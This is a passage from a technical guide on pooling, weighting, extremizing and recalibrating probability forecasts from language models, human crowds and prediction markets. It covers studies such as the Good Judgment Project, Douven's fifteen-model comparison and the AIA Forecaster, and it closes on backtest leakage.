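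This time the difference between polls and markets could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Who took part mattered much more. The full formula improved on the plain mean by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for elite ones, while replacing ordinary forecasters with elite ones improved the plain mean by 27%. The plain mean of two elite teams, about 28 people, did better than the full formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters. Someone combining AI forecasts should therefore expect to gain more from using better models than from improving the formula.

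The two studies also used different kinds of market. In the earlier study, traders dealt with one another, so a question that interested few people had few offers to accept. The later study used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. On a yes-or-no question, it sets the log-odds of the price to the number of Yes shares traded minus the number of No shares, divided by a constant. With GJP's constant of 250, buying 100 Yes shares moves the price from 50% to 59.9%. When GJP ran both kinds of market side by side on 147 questions, the one with the market maker scored 0.106 and the one without scored 0.123 (p = 0.024). The gap was widest on questions with few traders.

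Ten models would make a very thin market, so a builder who wants models to trade should use a market maker. But good polls did at least as well as markets, so there is little reason to set up a market.

### Twelve models and 925 people

The best-known early test of pooling language models' forecasts, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), ran from October 2023 to January 2024. It put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live Metaculus tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, ran each model three times, and took the median of all the answers. This median scored 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human forecasters.

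The researchers concluded that the two crowds were statistically indistinguishable, but with 31 questions the test could rule out only differences in score larger than about 0.08. That is more than the 0.05 by which the models beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. Not all of the 925 people answered every question, and the researchers recorded the human median within about two days of each question's opening, possibly before many people had answered. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds, although that difference could also be due to chance. The models shared a lean towards Yes, with an average forecast of 57%, while 45% of the questions resolved Yes.

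A second experiment tested two ways of combining model and human forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first made their own forecasts, then received the human median and could revise them. Both models improved, with Claude 2's score going from 0.22 to 0.15. But averaging the human median with the model's first forecast scored 0.12, significantly better than either model's revision. These human medians came from later in each question's forecasting period, so they were probably more accurate than the ones in the main comparison.

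Pooling has since become standard practice. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. The 2026 tournaments also produced a stronger version of the original result, with the median of ten selected bots matching paid Pros on three times as many questions. But Schoenegger and colleagues tried only the median, so their study doesn't show whether another way of combining forecasts would have done better.

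### Learned weights for fifteen models

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared several rules for combining the same forecasts. Fifteen models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without searching the web. Douven scored the rules on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

Two of the rules needed training data, so Douven fitted them on 160 earlier questions. Logistic regression multiplies each model's probability by a fitted weight, adds the results and a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds of the event. The other rule, a small neural network, can also learn more complicated patterns, such as giving weight to one model's forecast only when another model's forecast differs from it.

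| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned rules, logistic regression and a neural network, beat all fifteen models and every simple average. But logistic regression did only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and the neural network did worse. The simple averages did much worse than the 50% baseline, which means the models were often confidently wrong. Their overconfidence also explains why the mean beat the median here, because the mean moves the combined forecast towards 50% when models disagree. The mean of the log-odds, which gives confident answers more influence, did worse than the median.

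#### Crowd wisdom or bias correction?

Douven argues that the learned rules use the whole group of models rather than just following the best one, because the size of a model's weight in the regression had almost no relation to its accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08). The size of the weight was more closely related to how much the model's errors differed from the other models' errors (0.48). Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. In Douven's view, a model with a distinctive bias is useful even if its own forecasts are poor.

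The correlation of 0.48 comes from only fifteen models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Weights of this kind are also unstable. When two models give similar forecasts, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight without changing the result much, and replacing a few of the questions might reverse the signs. Some models' training data covered the outcomes of the 160 earlier questions, so the weights may partly reflect memorized outcomes.

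Most of the improvement seems to come from correcting a shared bias. Logistic regression lowered the score by 0.072, from 0.313 to 0.241. Answering 50% on every question, without using any of the fifteen models, would have lowered it by 0.063, nearly nine tenths as much. The regression was better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from avoiding some very bad misses.

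Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. If Gemini Pro gives 80% and Claude Haiku 50%, the result is 57%. If both give 95%, the result is 50%. Since the difference must lie between −1 and 1, the formula can't produce a confident forecast, only one between 27% and 73%, and this accounts for much of its success.

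The learned rules were, however, better than the mean at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Given one of each, the mean gave the higher probability to the event that happened 50% of the time, no better than chance. Logistic regression did so 63% of the time and the neural network 66%. Moving every forecast towards 50% can't produce this improvement, because it leaves their order unchanged. With 94 questions, though, the true figure for the regression could be from about 52% to 75%.

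Both explanations are partly right, but the bias correction matters much more and doesn't need fifteen weights. A builder can check this by fitting a single correction to the plain mean and comparing it with the full regression on later questions. Models that can search may also need less correction. On all 208 questions in Douven's original set, the models' mean scored 0.266, while Manifold's price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. Weighting the models differently could not have supplied news that was missing from all their training data.

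### Letting another model combine the forecasts

A formula can't distinguish a mistaken outlier from the only model that found the decisive evidence, so somebody has to check the outlier's source. Suppose four models answer 30% and a fifth, which has found an official announcement, answers 98%. The median is 30%, the mean is 44% and the mean of the log-odds is 53%. All three are far too low if the announcement is genuine, and both means are too high if the fifth model misread it.

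#### The AIA Forecaster's supervisor

The AIA Forecaster, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses a language model as a supervisor to combine the forecasts of ten agents. The agents first research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. The supervisor then reads their written reasoning, looks for disagreements, and runs its own searches to resolve them, often by checking a fact or looking up a base rate.

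Finally, the supervisor gives a new forecast and rates its confidence (high, medium or low) that the change is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the plain mean of the ten agents' forecasts. A fixed adjustment then moves the result away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues tested alternatives to this design on ForecastBench questions from 2024, leaving out the final adjustment.

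| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One agent, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor reads everything but cannot search | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten agents | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches and may replace the mean | 0.1125 |

A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than the mean of the forecasts. Alur and colleagues examined its reasoning and found that it focused too much on outliers. It did no better than chance at picking the best forecast. The supervisor helped only when it could look for new information and the system could ignore its less confident changes. The comparison doesn't show which of these two features mattered more.

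Averaging produced most of the gain, lowering the score by 0.0042, and the supervisor lowered it by another 0.0015. The supervisor's gain is too small to be sure of. Alur and colleagues also report a second single-agent score, 0.1199, which differs from the one in the table by more than that gain. The supervisor also searched for news about events that had already happened, so it may have found some outcomes. The researchers checked the agents' searches for such leakage but ran that check without the supervisor.

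#### Cassi's system

Cassi's system also uses a model to combine forecasts. As Bastani and colleagues described it in January 2026, the system breaks a question into smaller ones, turns these into searches, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and writes the final forecast. On market questions, a model reviews that forecast if it differs greatly from the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the design was much the same in July, but that the system had improved at gathering and organising information.

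Cassi's combining model writes every final forecast, while the AIA Forecaster uses the mean unless its supervisor is confident. No one has published a comparison of Cassi's method with a plain average of the same forecasts. In January, xAI's entry, which averaged eight answers from one model, tied with Cassi's for second place. A plain average was clearly good enough to compete, but the tie doesn't show that Cassi's combining model was useless, because the two entries used different models.

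A supervisor is most likely to be worth running when the forecasts are far apart. If ten agents all answer between 28% and 33%, there is little disagreement to resolve, and a builder can skip the supervisor.

### Mixing an AI forecast with a market price

If a prediction market covers the same question, its price can be included as another forecast. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, scored 0.126, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the AI forecast and two thirds on the market, scored 0.106.

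It may seem odd that mixing in a less accurate forecast can improve on a more accurate one, but the formula for the mixture's score shows why. Let A be the AI system's Brier score, M the market's score, and C the average product of their errors. If the AI forecast gets weight w, the mixture's score is

w²A + 2w(1 − w)C + (1 − w)²M

and the best weight is

w = (M − C) / (A + M − 2C)

The AI forecast's weight is above zero whenever C is smaller than M. If neither forecaster is biased, this means the correlation between their errors must be below √(M/A), so the less accurate the AI forecast is, the more its errors must differ from the market's for it to get any weight. The weights and scores that Alur and colleagues found imply a C of about 0.097, or an error correlation of about 0.82. This is below the limit of about 0.94 for these scores, but the limit would fall to about 0.67 if the AI system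 scored 0.25.

In the actual test, equal weights would have scored about 0.1075, still better than the market. A builder without the data to fit a weight can therefore get most of the benefit by taking a plain average, as long as the two forecasts are of similar quality.

Mixing the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices didn't help on 76 ForecastBench market questions, where the system scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079 (lower is better). But the system had already seen the market price when it scored 0.075, and without it scored 0.085. Mixing in the price again would count it twice. A builder should either show the models the price or add it afterwards, though the evidence doesn't settle which is better. Showing the price helped the AIA Forecaster and Cassi's system, but in the 2024 experiment, averaging GPT-4's and Claude 2's forecasts with the human median worked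 better than showing the models that median.

People can also contribute information that a better forecaster lacks. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that, in GJP's tournament, combining people's stated probabilities with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models on picking the real research abstract from a pair in which the other had altered results. A logistic regression combined their choices, giving more weight to confident ones. The neuroscientists were slightly less accurate than the models, but adding a human improved every team of models, and a human and a model together did better than two models.

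This worked because people and models found different abstracts difficult, and because both were more often right when they were more confident. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. They chose models that were only a little better than the humans, since a much stronger model might have left the humans nothing to add. The abstracts described finished studies, so the task tested scientific judgment more than foresight.

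### Which rule to use

The right rule for combining forecasts depends mainly on how many past questions with known outcomes the builder has. Alur and colleagues used 322 events to estimate a single weight, the AI forecast's share of the mixture, and its plausible range still ran from 0.12 to 0.47. Fifteen weights fitted on 160 questions will be far less certain. Douven recommends that future work use at least 200 to 300 questions free of leakage. The thresholds in the following table are rough.

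| Past questions | Rule |
|---|---|
| None | The median, with one vote for each model |
| Fewer than 100 | The same, after removing models that are clearly worse |
| 100 to 300 | The mean, median or mean of log-odds, if one is clearly better than the others; a fitted weight for the market price, if there is one |
| More than 300 | A weight for each model, kept fairly close to equal and never negative |

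The median is the safer choice at first because the builder doesn't yet know which models sometimes misread questions. If a market price is available, the builder can average it with the models' median until there are enough questions to fit a weight.

Negative weights are risky even when they improve the score on past questions. If a developer updates a negatively weighted model and its forecasts get better, the combined forecast will get worse. Any fitted weight can become outdated in this way, so a model that has changed should go back to an average weight until it has a new track record.

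## Making the combined forecast more extreme

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) finished by moving its combined forecast away from 50%. The usual rule replaces a pooled probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a number that the builder chooses in advance or fits on past questions. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and a forecast of 30% becomes 15.5%. On the log-odds scale, the rule simply multiplies by a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which some statisticians call antiextremizing.

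| Pooled forecast | a = 0.7 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 57.5% | 59.9% | 64.6% |
| 70% | 64.4% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 97% | 91.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.997% |

The rule never moves a forecast across 50%. If the pool leans the wrong way on a question, extremizing makes its score worse.

### Two reasons an average can be too cautious

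*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why GJP's averages needed this adjustment. The first reason is that random error near the ends of the probability scale is lopsided, which pulls the mean towards 50%. For example, if the available evidence justifies 95% and three forecasters answer 81%, 95% and 98.8%, the mean is 91.6%. Setting a to 1.23 would restore it to 95%. The median is already 95%, as is the mean of the log-odds when converted back to a probability, so neither needs this correction.

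The researchers were therefore puzzled to find that extremizing also improved the median. Their second reason explains this. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence and knows it. Someone with one piece of news that points strongly to Yes will give a less extreme forecast than that news alone suggests, because the missing information might point to No. This caution is sensible and can make each person well calibrated. But the group has more evidence than any member, so the average of the members' forecasts is too cautious.

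Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each reads one report and moves to 70%. If the three reports are independent, the forecasters' log-odds add up, and the right pooled answer is 92.7%, which the rule gives with a = 3. If all three read the same report, the right answer is still 70%, and a should be 1. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so a builder can't tell from them alone which a is right.

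Most groups fall between these extremes. In a simple model where each of k forecasters sees a normally distributed signal and the noise in any two signals has correlation r, the right a is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is also the formula for the effective number of forecasters. With three forecasters and r = 0.5, a is 1.5 and the pooled answer is 78%. But a builder can't use the correlation between forecasters' errors on past questions as r, because those errors are measured against the same outcomes, which inflates the correlation.

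Using too large an a can make a forecast worse than answering 50%. If 70% is right, answering 92.7% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, while answering 50% raises it only to 0.25. The opposite error, answering 70% when 92.7% is right, also adds about 0.05. On Metaculus's logarithmic head-to-head scale, though, the overconfident answer scores an average of 23 points below the right one, and the overcautious answer scores only 16 below. A builder whose system will be scored logarithmically should therefore choose the smaller a when in doubt.

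### The values that fitted GJP's data

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula that multiplies the average log-odds by a single fitted number. In tests on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters, the formula beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Because it has only one number to fit, it is also less likely than a more elaborate formula to fit noise in the data.

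Baron and colleagues fitted the parameter *a* to 80 yes-or-no questions from GJP's first year. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooled forecast | Best a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needed a larger *a* than the median because lopsided errors distort only the mean. The less expert half needed a larger *a* than the more expert half, presumably because each person in it had seen less of the evidence. In both halves, the median was more accurate than the mean before extremizing but less accurate afterwards. A builder should therefore compare combining rules after fitting *a* for each one.

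These values are less certain than they look. Baron and colleagues estimated the error in a by leaving out one question at a time and reporting how much the fitted values varied, which gave 0.03 to 0.09. We have to multiply that variation by about nine to get a standard error, which is about 0.45 for the 2.43. The researchers also excluded two questions. One was a near miss, and the other was a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Removing a question of the second kind makes extremizing look better. The researchers also computed the scores on the same questions they used to fit a, and they describe the results as illustrative.

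#### Teams and superforecasters

AI Impacts reports that GJP varied the amount of extremizing depending on how diverse and sophisticated the pool was. Superforecasters' averages needed less extremizing because each superforecaster had already found more of the available evidence and their forecasts contained less noise.

Team members also needed less extremizing because they shared evidence. In the example with three independent reports, if the forecasters told one another what they had read, each should forecast 92.7%, and the pooled forecast should be the same. Extremizing it with a = 3 would count every report three times and give 99.95%. On Metaculus's scale, that forecast would score about 30 points lower on average than 92.7%.

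Making the combined forecast more extreme may still help when superforecasters work apart. Alur and colleagues found that an a of 1.72 gave the superforecasters' median forecast its best score on the 2024 ForecastBench questions, which they answered largely on their own. But that value was also fitted after the outcomes were known.

#### Doubts about the human evidence

One expert told AI Impacts that newer data suggested extremizing had succeeded in GJP's tournament by a fluke. The expert reasoned that extremizing should produce small gains most of the time and large losses occasionally, so it can look better than it is over a short run of questions without a surprise. The China Sea question was one such surprise. A forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens, and extremizing it with a = 2 worsens the score to 0.98.

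Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. For the fifteen language models that Douven tested, the best a would have been close to 0, because their average couldn't distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. The right a depends on who is forecasting and what they know, so a value from GJP won't necessarily be right for another platform.

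### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked how much to extremize without knowing how far the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They judged each rule by how it performs under the kind of overlap that is worst for it, and looked for the rule that did best by this measure.

Their rule starts from the prior, which is the estimate that everyone would give before seeing any evidence. It takes the average forecast and multiplies its distance from the prior by a factor d:

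prior + d × (average − prior)

The recommended d grows with the number of forecasters. It is 1.29 for two, 1.42 for three, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) for very large groups.

Neyman and Roughgarden compare the combined forecast with that of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence. With five forecasters, the plain average guarantees 34% of the improvement over the prior that such a person could achieve, and extremizing guarantees 41%. If whoever combines the forecasts doesn't know the prior, no rule can guarantee more than 36%.

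The guarantee has several conditions:

- Each forecaster makes the best possible estimate from their own evidence. If the forecasters are overconfident, the result doesn't apply.
- Each additional piece of evidence is worth less when the group already has more. This fails if two people each see one of two coin flips and the question is whether the coins match. Each person has to answer 50%, although together they know the answer, and no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.
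- The builder knows the prior.

The right factor ranges from 1 (no extremizing) when the forecasters' evidence is fully correlated to as much as the number of forecasters when it is independent. A builder who knows that the models read the same articles therefore has good reason to use a smaller factor.

The proof also concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and the rule multiplies the average estimate's distance from the prior by a factor. Applied to probabilities, this can give impossible results. If the average probability is 80% and the prior is 50%, a factor of √3 gives 102%. Many people avoid this by applying the factor to log-odds, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

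#### Moving away from the base rate

Extremizing away from 50% can go in the wrong direction when the prior is far from 50%. In the railway example, the base rate was 20%, the three models' average was 33%, and all their news together justified 67%. The usual rule with a = 3 would lower the forecast from 33% to 11%. Starting from the base rate gives the right answer. If L is the pooled log-odds and L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, the adjusted log-odds are

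L₀ + a × (L − L₀)

and with a = 3 this gives 67%.

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) tested both versions on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the rules in the table gave more weight to recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 |
| Extremized away from 50%, a = 1.55, fitted on these questions | 0.111 |
| Extremized away from 50%, factor from Neyman and Roughgarden | 0.111 |
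| Extremized away from 36%, factor from Neyman and Roughgarden | 0.106 |

The factor from theory did as well as one fitted on the same questions, which suggests that overfitting doesn't explain the whole benefit of extremizing. The best rule moved forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved Yes. Sevilla could know that share only after the questions resolved, but it seems to have been fairly stable over time on Metaculus. A builder could use the share from earlier questions of the same kind.

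Neyman told Sevilla that the theory offers guidance but builders should derive the extremizing factor from data. In a comment on the post, one of the paper's authors also suspected that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts are close together, since people who agree probably know the same things.

### Which reasons hold for language models

The first reason, random error, applies to models only if the builder averages probabilities and the forecasts vary a lot. Runs of a single model may vary little. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each question, and its forecasts on market questions had a standard deviation of only about three percentage points. With so little variation, the mean and median are almost the same, and there is hardly any lopsided error to correct.

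Failed runs can create a similar problem. If four runs give 95% and the fifth crashes and defaults to 50%, the mean falls to 86% and the mean of log-odds falls to 91%. It's better to leave the failed run out than to extremize, which would hide the error on questions where a run failed but make the forecasts on all the others too confident.

The second reason, separate evidence, is much weaker for models than it was for GJP's volunteers, because models often see the same news and share much of their training data. It is a good reason to extremize only when the builder has deliberately given the models different material and they haven't yet exchanged it.

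Language models may also need adjustment even when their forecasts aren't combined, because a single model may hedge, giving 60% when its own evidence justifies 75%. Correcting this is called recalibration. It can use the same formula as extremizing, but the correction for hedging should stay the same however many models the system uses, whereas the correction for separate evidence needs a larger a as the group grows. A builder who mistakes hedging for separate evidence might raise a after adding more copies of the same model, and make the system overconfident.

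### Platt scaling

The standard tool for recalibration is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers on past questions:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

The parameter a changes how confident the forecasts are, and b corrects a general lean towards Yes or No. With a = 1.3 and b = −0.4, a forecast of 70% becomes 67% and one of 30% becomes 18%. When b is 0, Platt scaling is the same as the extremizing rule. Extremizing away from a base rate is also a special case, with b = (1 − a) × L₀.

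Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.0005) and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. These improvements show that the bots had consistent errors that a simple formula could reduce. They aren't evidence for extremizing in particular, because Platt scaling can also improve a score by making forecasts less extreme or by correcting a lean towards Yes.

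In Metaculus's 2024 comparison, events to which the AI team gave 29% happened only 12% of the time. Setting a to 2.2 would correct this, as would leaving a at 1 and setting b to −1.1. But the first correction would raise a forecast of 71% to 88%, while the second would lower it to 45%. A builder needs results from both low and high forecasts to know which correction is right.

Recalibration can also distort comparisons between AI systems and people. On 177 Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved the Brier score of Phan and colleagues' system from 0.0999 to 0.0934, ahead of the human crowd's 0.0952. But nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

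#### The AIA Forecaster's correction

The AIA Forecaster's last step is Platt scaling, with a fixed at √3 and b at 0. Alur and colleagues took √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid fitting a on the questions they used to test the system. The table compares several corrections to the average of ten agents on ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
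| Mean of log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on other questions in the same test | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The fixed correction lowered the score by 0.0064, which is more than the system gained by averaging ten agents instead of using one, and about four times what it gained from its supervisor. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, since the correction could change forecasts near 0% or 100% only slightly.

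Fitting the correction on similar questions did slightly better than using the fixed factor, but fitting it on a different set of questions kept only a little more than half of the gain. A builder who borrows another system's value of a, or fits one on an old benchmark, should therefore expect less benefit than in the original test.

Neyman and Roughgarden's theory probably doesn't explain why √3 worked here. They assume that each forecaster is well calibrated and recommend √3 only for very large groups, while the AIA Forecaster uses ten runs of one model. Alur and colleagues think √3 helped because it offset the model's hedging, which they attribute to training on human ratings. The best a in hindsight was 2.27, higher than the superforecasters' 1.72. But because this a was fitted to the average of ten runs, it could reflect both hedging and the different news that each run found.

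Their two examples of hedging are not very convincing. In one, the model cut its forecast that a swimming record would survive another month from 98% to 97%, to allow for unknown risks. But the Olympics took place that month, so some extra caution was reasonable. In the other, it gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, and the index had risen in about 61% of past months. Both events turned out as the model thought likely, but that doesn't show its probabilities were too low.

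#### Murphy's forecaster

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, is more cautious. Its agent keeps a written summary with a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it after every search. The system then combines five runs.

To do so, Murphy averages the log-odds of the five runs and multiplies the result by

a = the larger of f and 1 − c × s

where s is the standard deviation of the five log-odds, and past questions determine f and c. If c is 0.2, f is 0.5 and s is 1, then a is 0.8. Since a can never exceed 1, this step can pull a forecast towards 50% but can't extremize it. When Murphy fitted the two numbers on ForecastBench questions, the best choice was an a of 1 for every question. So this step neither shrank nor extremized the forecasts, and the system used the plain mean of log-odds.

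A separate calibration step can move forecasts in either direction. It uses Platt scaling plus an offset for each source of questions, because the system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains, which were about twice as large when the model hadn't seen a market price or other crowd forecast. Crowd forecasts are often well calibrated already, so forecasts based on them need less correction.

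Murphy's rule makes the forecast less extreme when runs disagree more, whereas the comment on Sevilla's post gives lower disagreement between experts as a reason to extremize less. Both can be sensible, because experts and model runs may disagree for different reasons. Experts may know different things, and combining their knowledge justifies more confidence. Runs of one model may disagree because the same facts can be interpreted in different ways, which justifies less confidence. Neither idea has strong evidence behind it, since the comment reports no test and Murphy's fitted rule did not use disagreement.

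### Caps on extreme forecasts

Many bot developers limit how extreme a forecast can be. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 38% of prize winners capped their forecasts. Among the winners, using a cap correlated with a bot's score (r = 0.48, p = 0.005), and 47% of the top 15 used one, compared with 29% of the bottom half. Like the survey's other correlations, this one doesn't show that caps caused the higher scores.

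The scoring rule gives a clearer reason to use caps. Suppose a bot answers 99.9% and the builder caps it at 97%. If the bot is right, the cap lowers its score by 2.9 points on Metaculus's scale. If the bot is wrong, the cap raises its score by 340 points. The cap helps if more than about one in 116 of the bot's 99.9% forecasts is wrong. A bot that sometimes misreads a date or a resolution rule could easily be wrong that often.

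A builder can use both caps and extremizing because they deal with different problems. Extremizing mostly changes forecasts in the middle of the scale, where a model may be too cautious, and a cap guards against rare blunders at the ends. The final cap should come after extremizing, which can push a capped forecast back over the limit. With a = √3, for example, a forecast capped at 97% becomes 99.8%. Murphy's agent can't submit a forecast outside the range from 2% to 98%, but the later calibration step could still move a forecast beyond it.

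Developers haven't settled on one approach. The AIA Forecaster always extremizes, Murphy's combining rule can only shrink forecasts, and most prize winners in the survey didn't use a cap. These systems use different models, sources and questions, so they may well need different corrections.

### Fitting a on past questions

A builder should start with a = 1 and change it only if there is good reason to in the system's own record. The builder should settle on the models, their searches and the combining rule before fitting a, because the best value applies only to that pool. If the models discuss the question or see a market price, the builder should fit a on forecasts made after that step.

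The value of a should be chosen using forecasts that the system made before anyone knew the outcomes. In a backtest, leaked information moves forecasts to the correct side of 50%, which makes a large value of a look better than it would be in live use. If the system forecast the same question on several dates, those forecasts should be kept together when the data is divided into fitting and test sets. Murphy notes that his calibration results may be too optimistic because the data used for fitting could include other forecasts on the same question.

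The next step is to find the a that gives the lowest log loss on the older two thirds of the questions. Trying every value from 0.3 to 3 in small steps is enough, and it's important to include values below 1. If the system consistently leans towards Yes or No, b should be fitted as well, but it should stay at 0 if the lean is small.

Even 100 questions can leave the best value of a uncertain. Suppose the pool gave 70% to one answer on each of 100 questions, and that answer was right 78 times. The best estimate of a is ln(0.78/0.22) divided by ln(0.7/0.3), or 1.49, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. That interval includes 1, the value at which the pool needs no adjustment.

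For this reason, a builder should move only part of the way from 1 to the fitted value. With n questions, a rough rule is

a to use = 1 + (fitted a − 1) × n / (n + 100)

In the example, this gives 1.25, and a forecast of 70% becomes 74%. With 300 questions, the builder would move three quarters of the way. The 100 in the formula reflects a judgment about how unusual a large correction should be, and a builder with evidence from similar systems could change it.

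The next step is to compare the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts on the most recent third of the questions, using both the Brier score and the log loss, which penalizes confident misses more heavily. If the adjustment doesn't help there, or if its advantage comes from only one or two questions, *a* should stay at 1.

It also helps to fit *a* separately for each model, after averaging its repeated runs. If *a* is about 1.5 for each model and for the pool, the models are probably hedging, and the correction should still work after the builder adds or removes a member. If *a* is about 1 for each model but 1.5 for the pool, the members probably have different evidence, and the builder should reduce *a* when the models start sharing their sources. When a developer updates one of the models, the builder should return *a* to 1, or at least closer to it, until the new pool has its own record.

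## Testing the system and recognising its failures

A pooled forecast can score well even when pooling added nothing, because one strong model might have done just as well alone. To check whether pooling helped, a builder has to run the alternatives, including the strongest model alone, on the same questions and compare the scores question by question.

### Five comparisons

Suppose a pool of three models, with fitted weights and extremizing, has a Brier score of 0.150 on 200 new questions. The alternatives score as follows:

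| Alternative | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the three members' own scores | 0.172 |
| The member that did best on earlier questions | 0.155 |
| Repeated runs of that member, for the same money as the pool | 0.149 |
| Plain median of the three models | 0.151 |
| Market price when the system submitted its forecasts | 0.140 |

The pool's lead over its average member is weak evidence that the system works well, because even a plain mean of the forecasts never does worse than the average member. Its lead over the best member is stronger evidence, provided the builder picked that member using earlier questions.

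In this example, averaging repeated runs of the best model does as well as the pool, so the pool's lead over a single run of that model probably comes from averaging more answers, not from mixing models. The median is almost as good as the pool, so the weights and extremizing add little. Copying the market price would have given a better forecast than any of these methods.

A system's forecasts should be compared with market prices from the date when its own information ended. In Douven's study of fifteen models, Manifold's closing prices scored 0.098, but its prices at the newest models' training cutoff, the date when their training data stop, scored 0.132. Douven therefore used the earlier prices for the main comparison. The models were still clearly less accurate than the market, but the closing prices would have exaggerated the gap.

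### Leakage through training data

A live test on 200 questions takes months, while a backtest on already resolved questions takes hours. But if a model's training data include news from after an event, the model may reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem called leakage.

Douven checked for this by comparing ten commercial models with five small open ones. On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the commercial models'. On 94 questions decided after every model's training had ended, it was only 8.9% worse. The small models scored about the same on both sets (0.345 and 0.340), but the commercial models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. Of those 94 questions, 48 came from the original set, and the gap on them was 13.4%, so the questions Douven added later don't explain most of the change.

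The ranking of individual models also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.53 between the two question sets. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change is luck, since 94 questions are too few to rank fifteen models reliably. But a builder who had chosen models for a team by their scores on the original 208 questions would have chosen them partly for having memorised the outcomes.

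#### Recent knowledge can look like leakage

Accuracy can also drop after a model's cutoff because its background knowledge goes out of date, so a drop doesn't prove leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that were decided at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the human crowd, on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 Brier points.

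The shrinking gap in Douven's study may therefore partly reflect the commercial models' more recent background knowledge. The 8.9% is still the more relevant figure for someone building a system, because a live system always forecasts events after its models' training cutoffs.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from legitimate recent knowledge. They propose two ways to bring in outside information:

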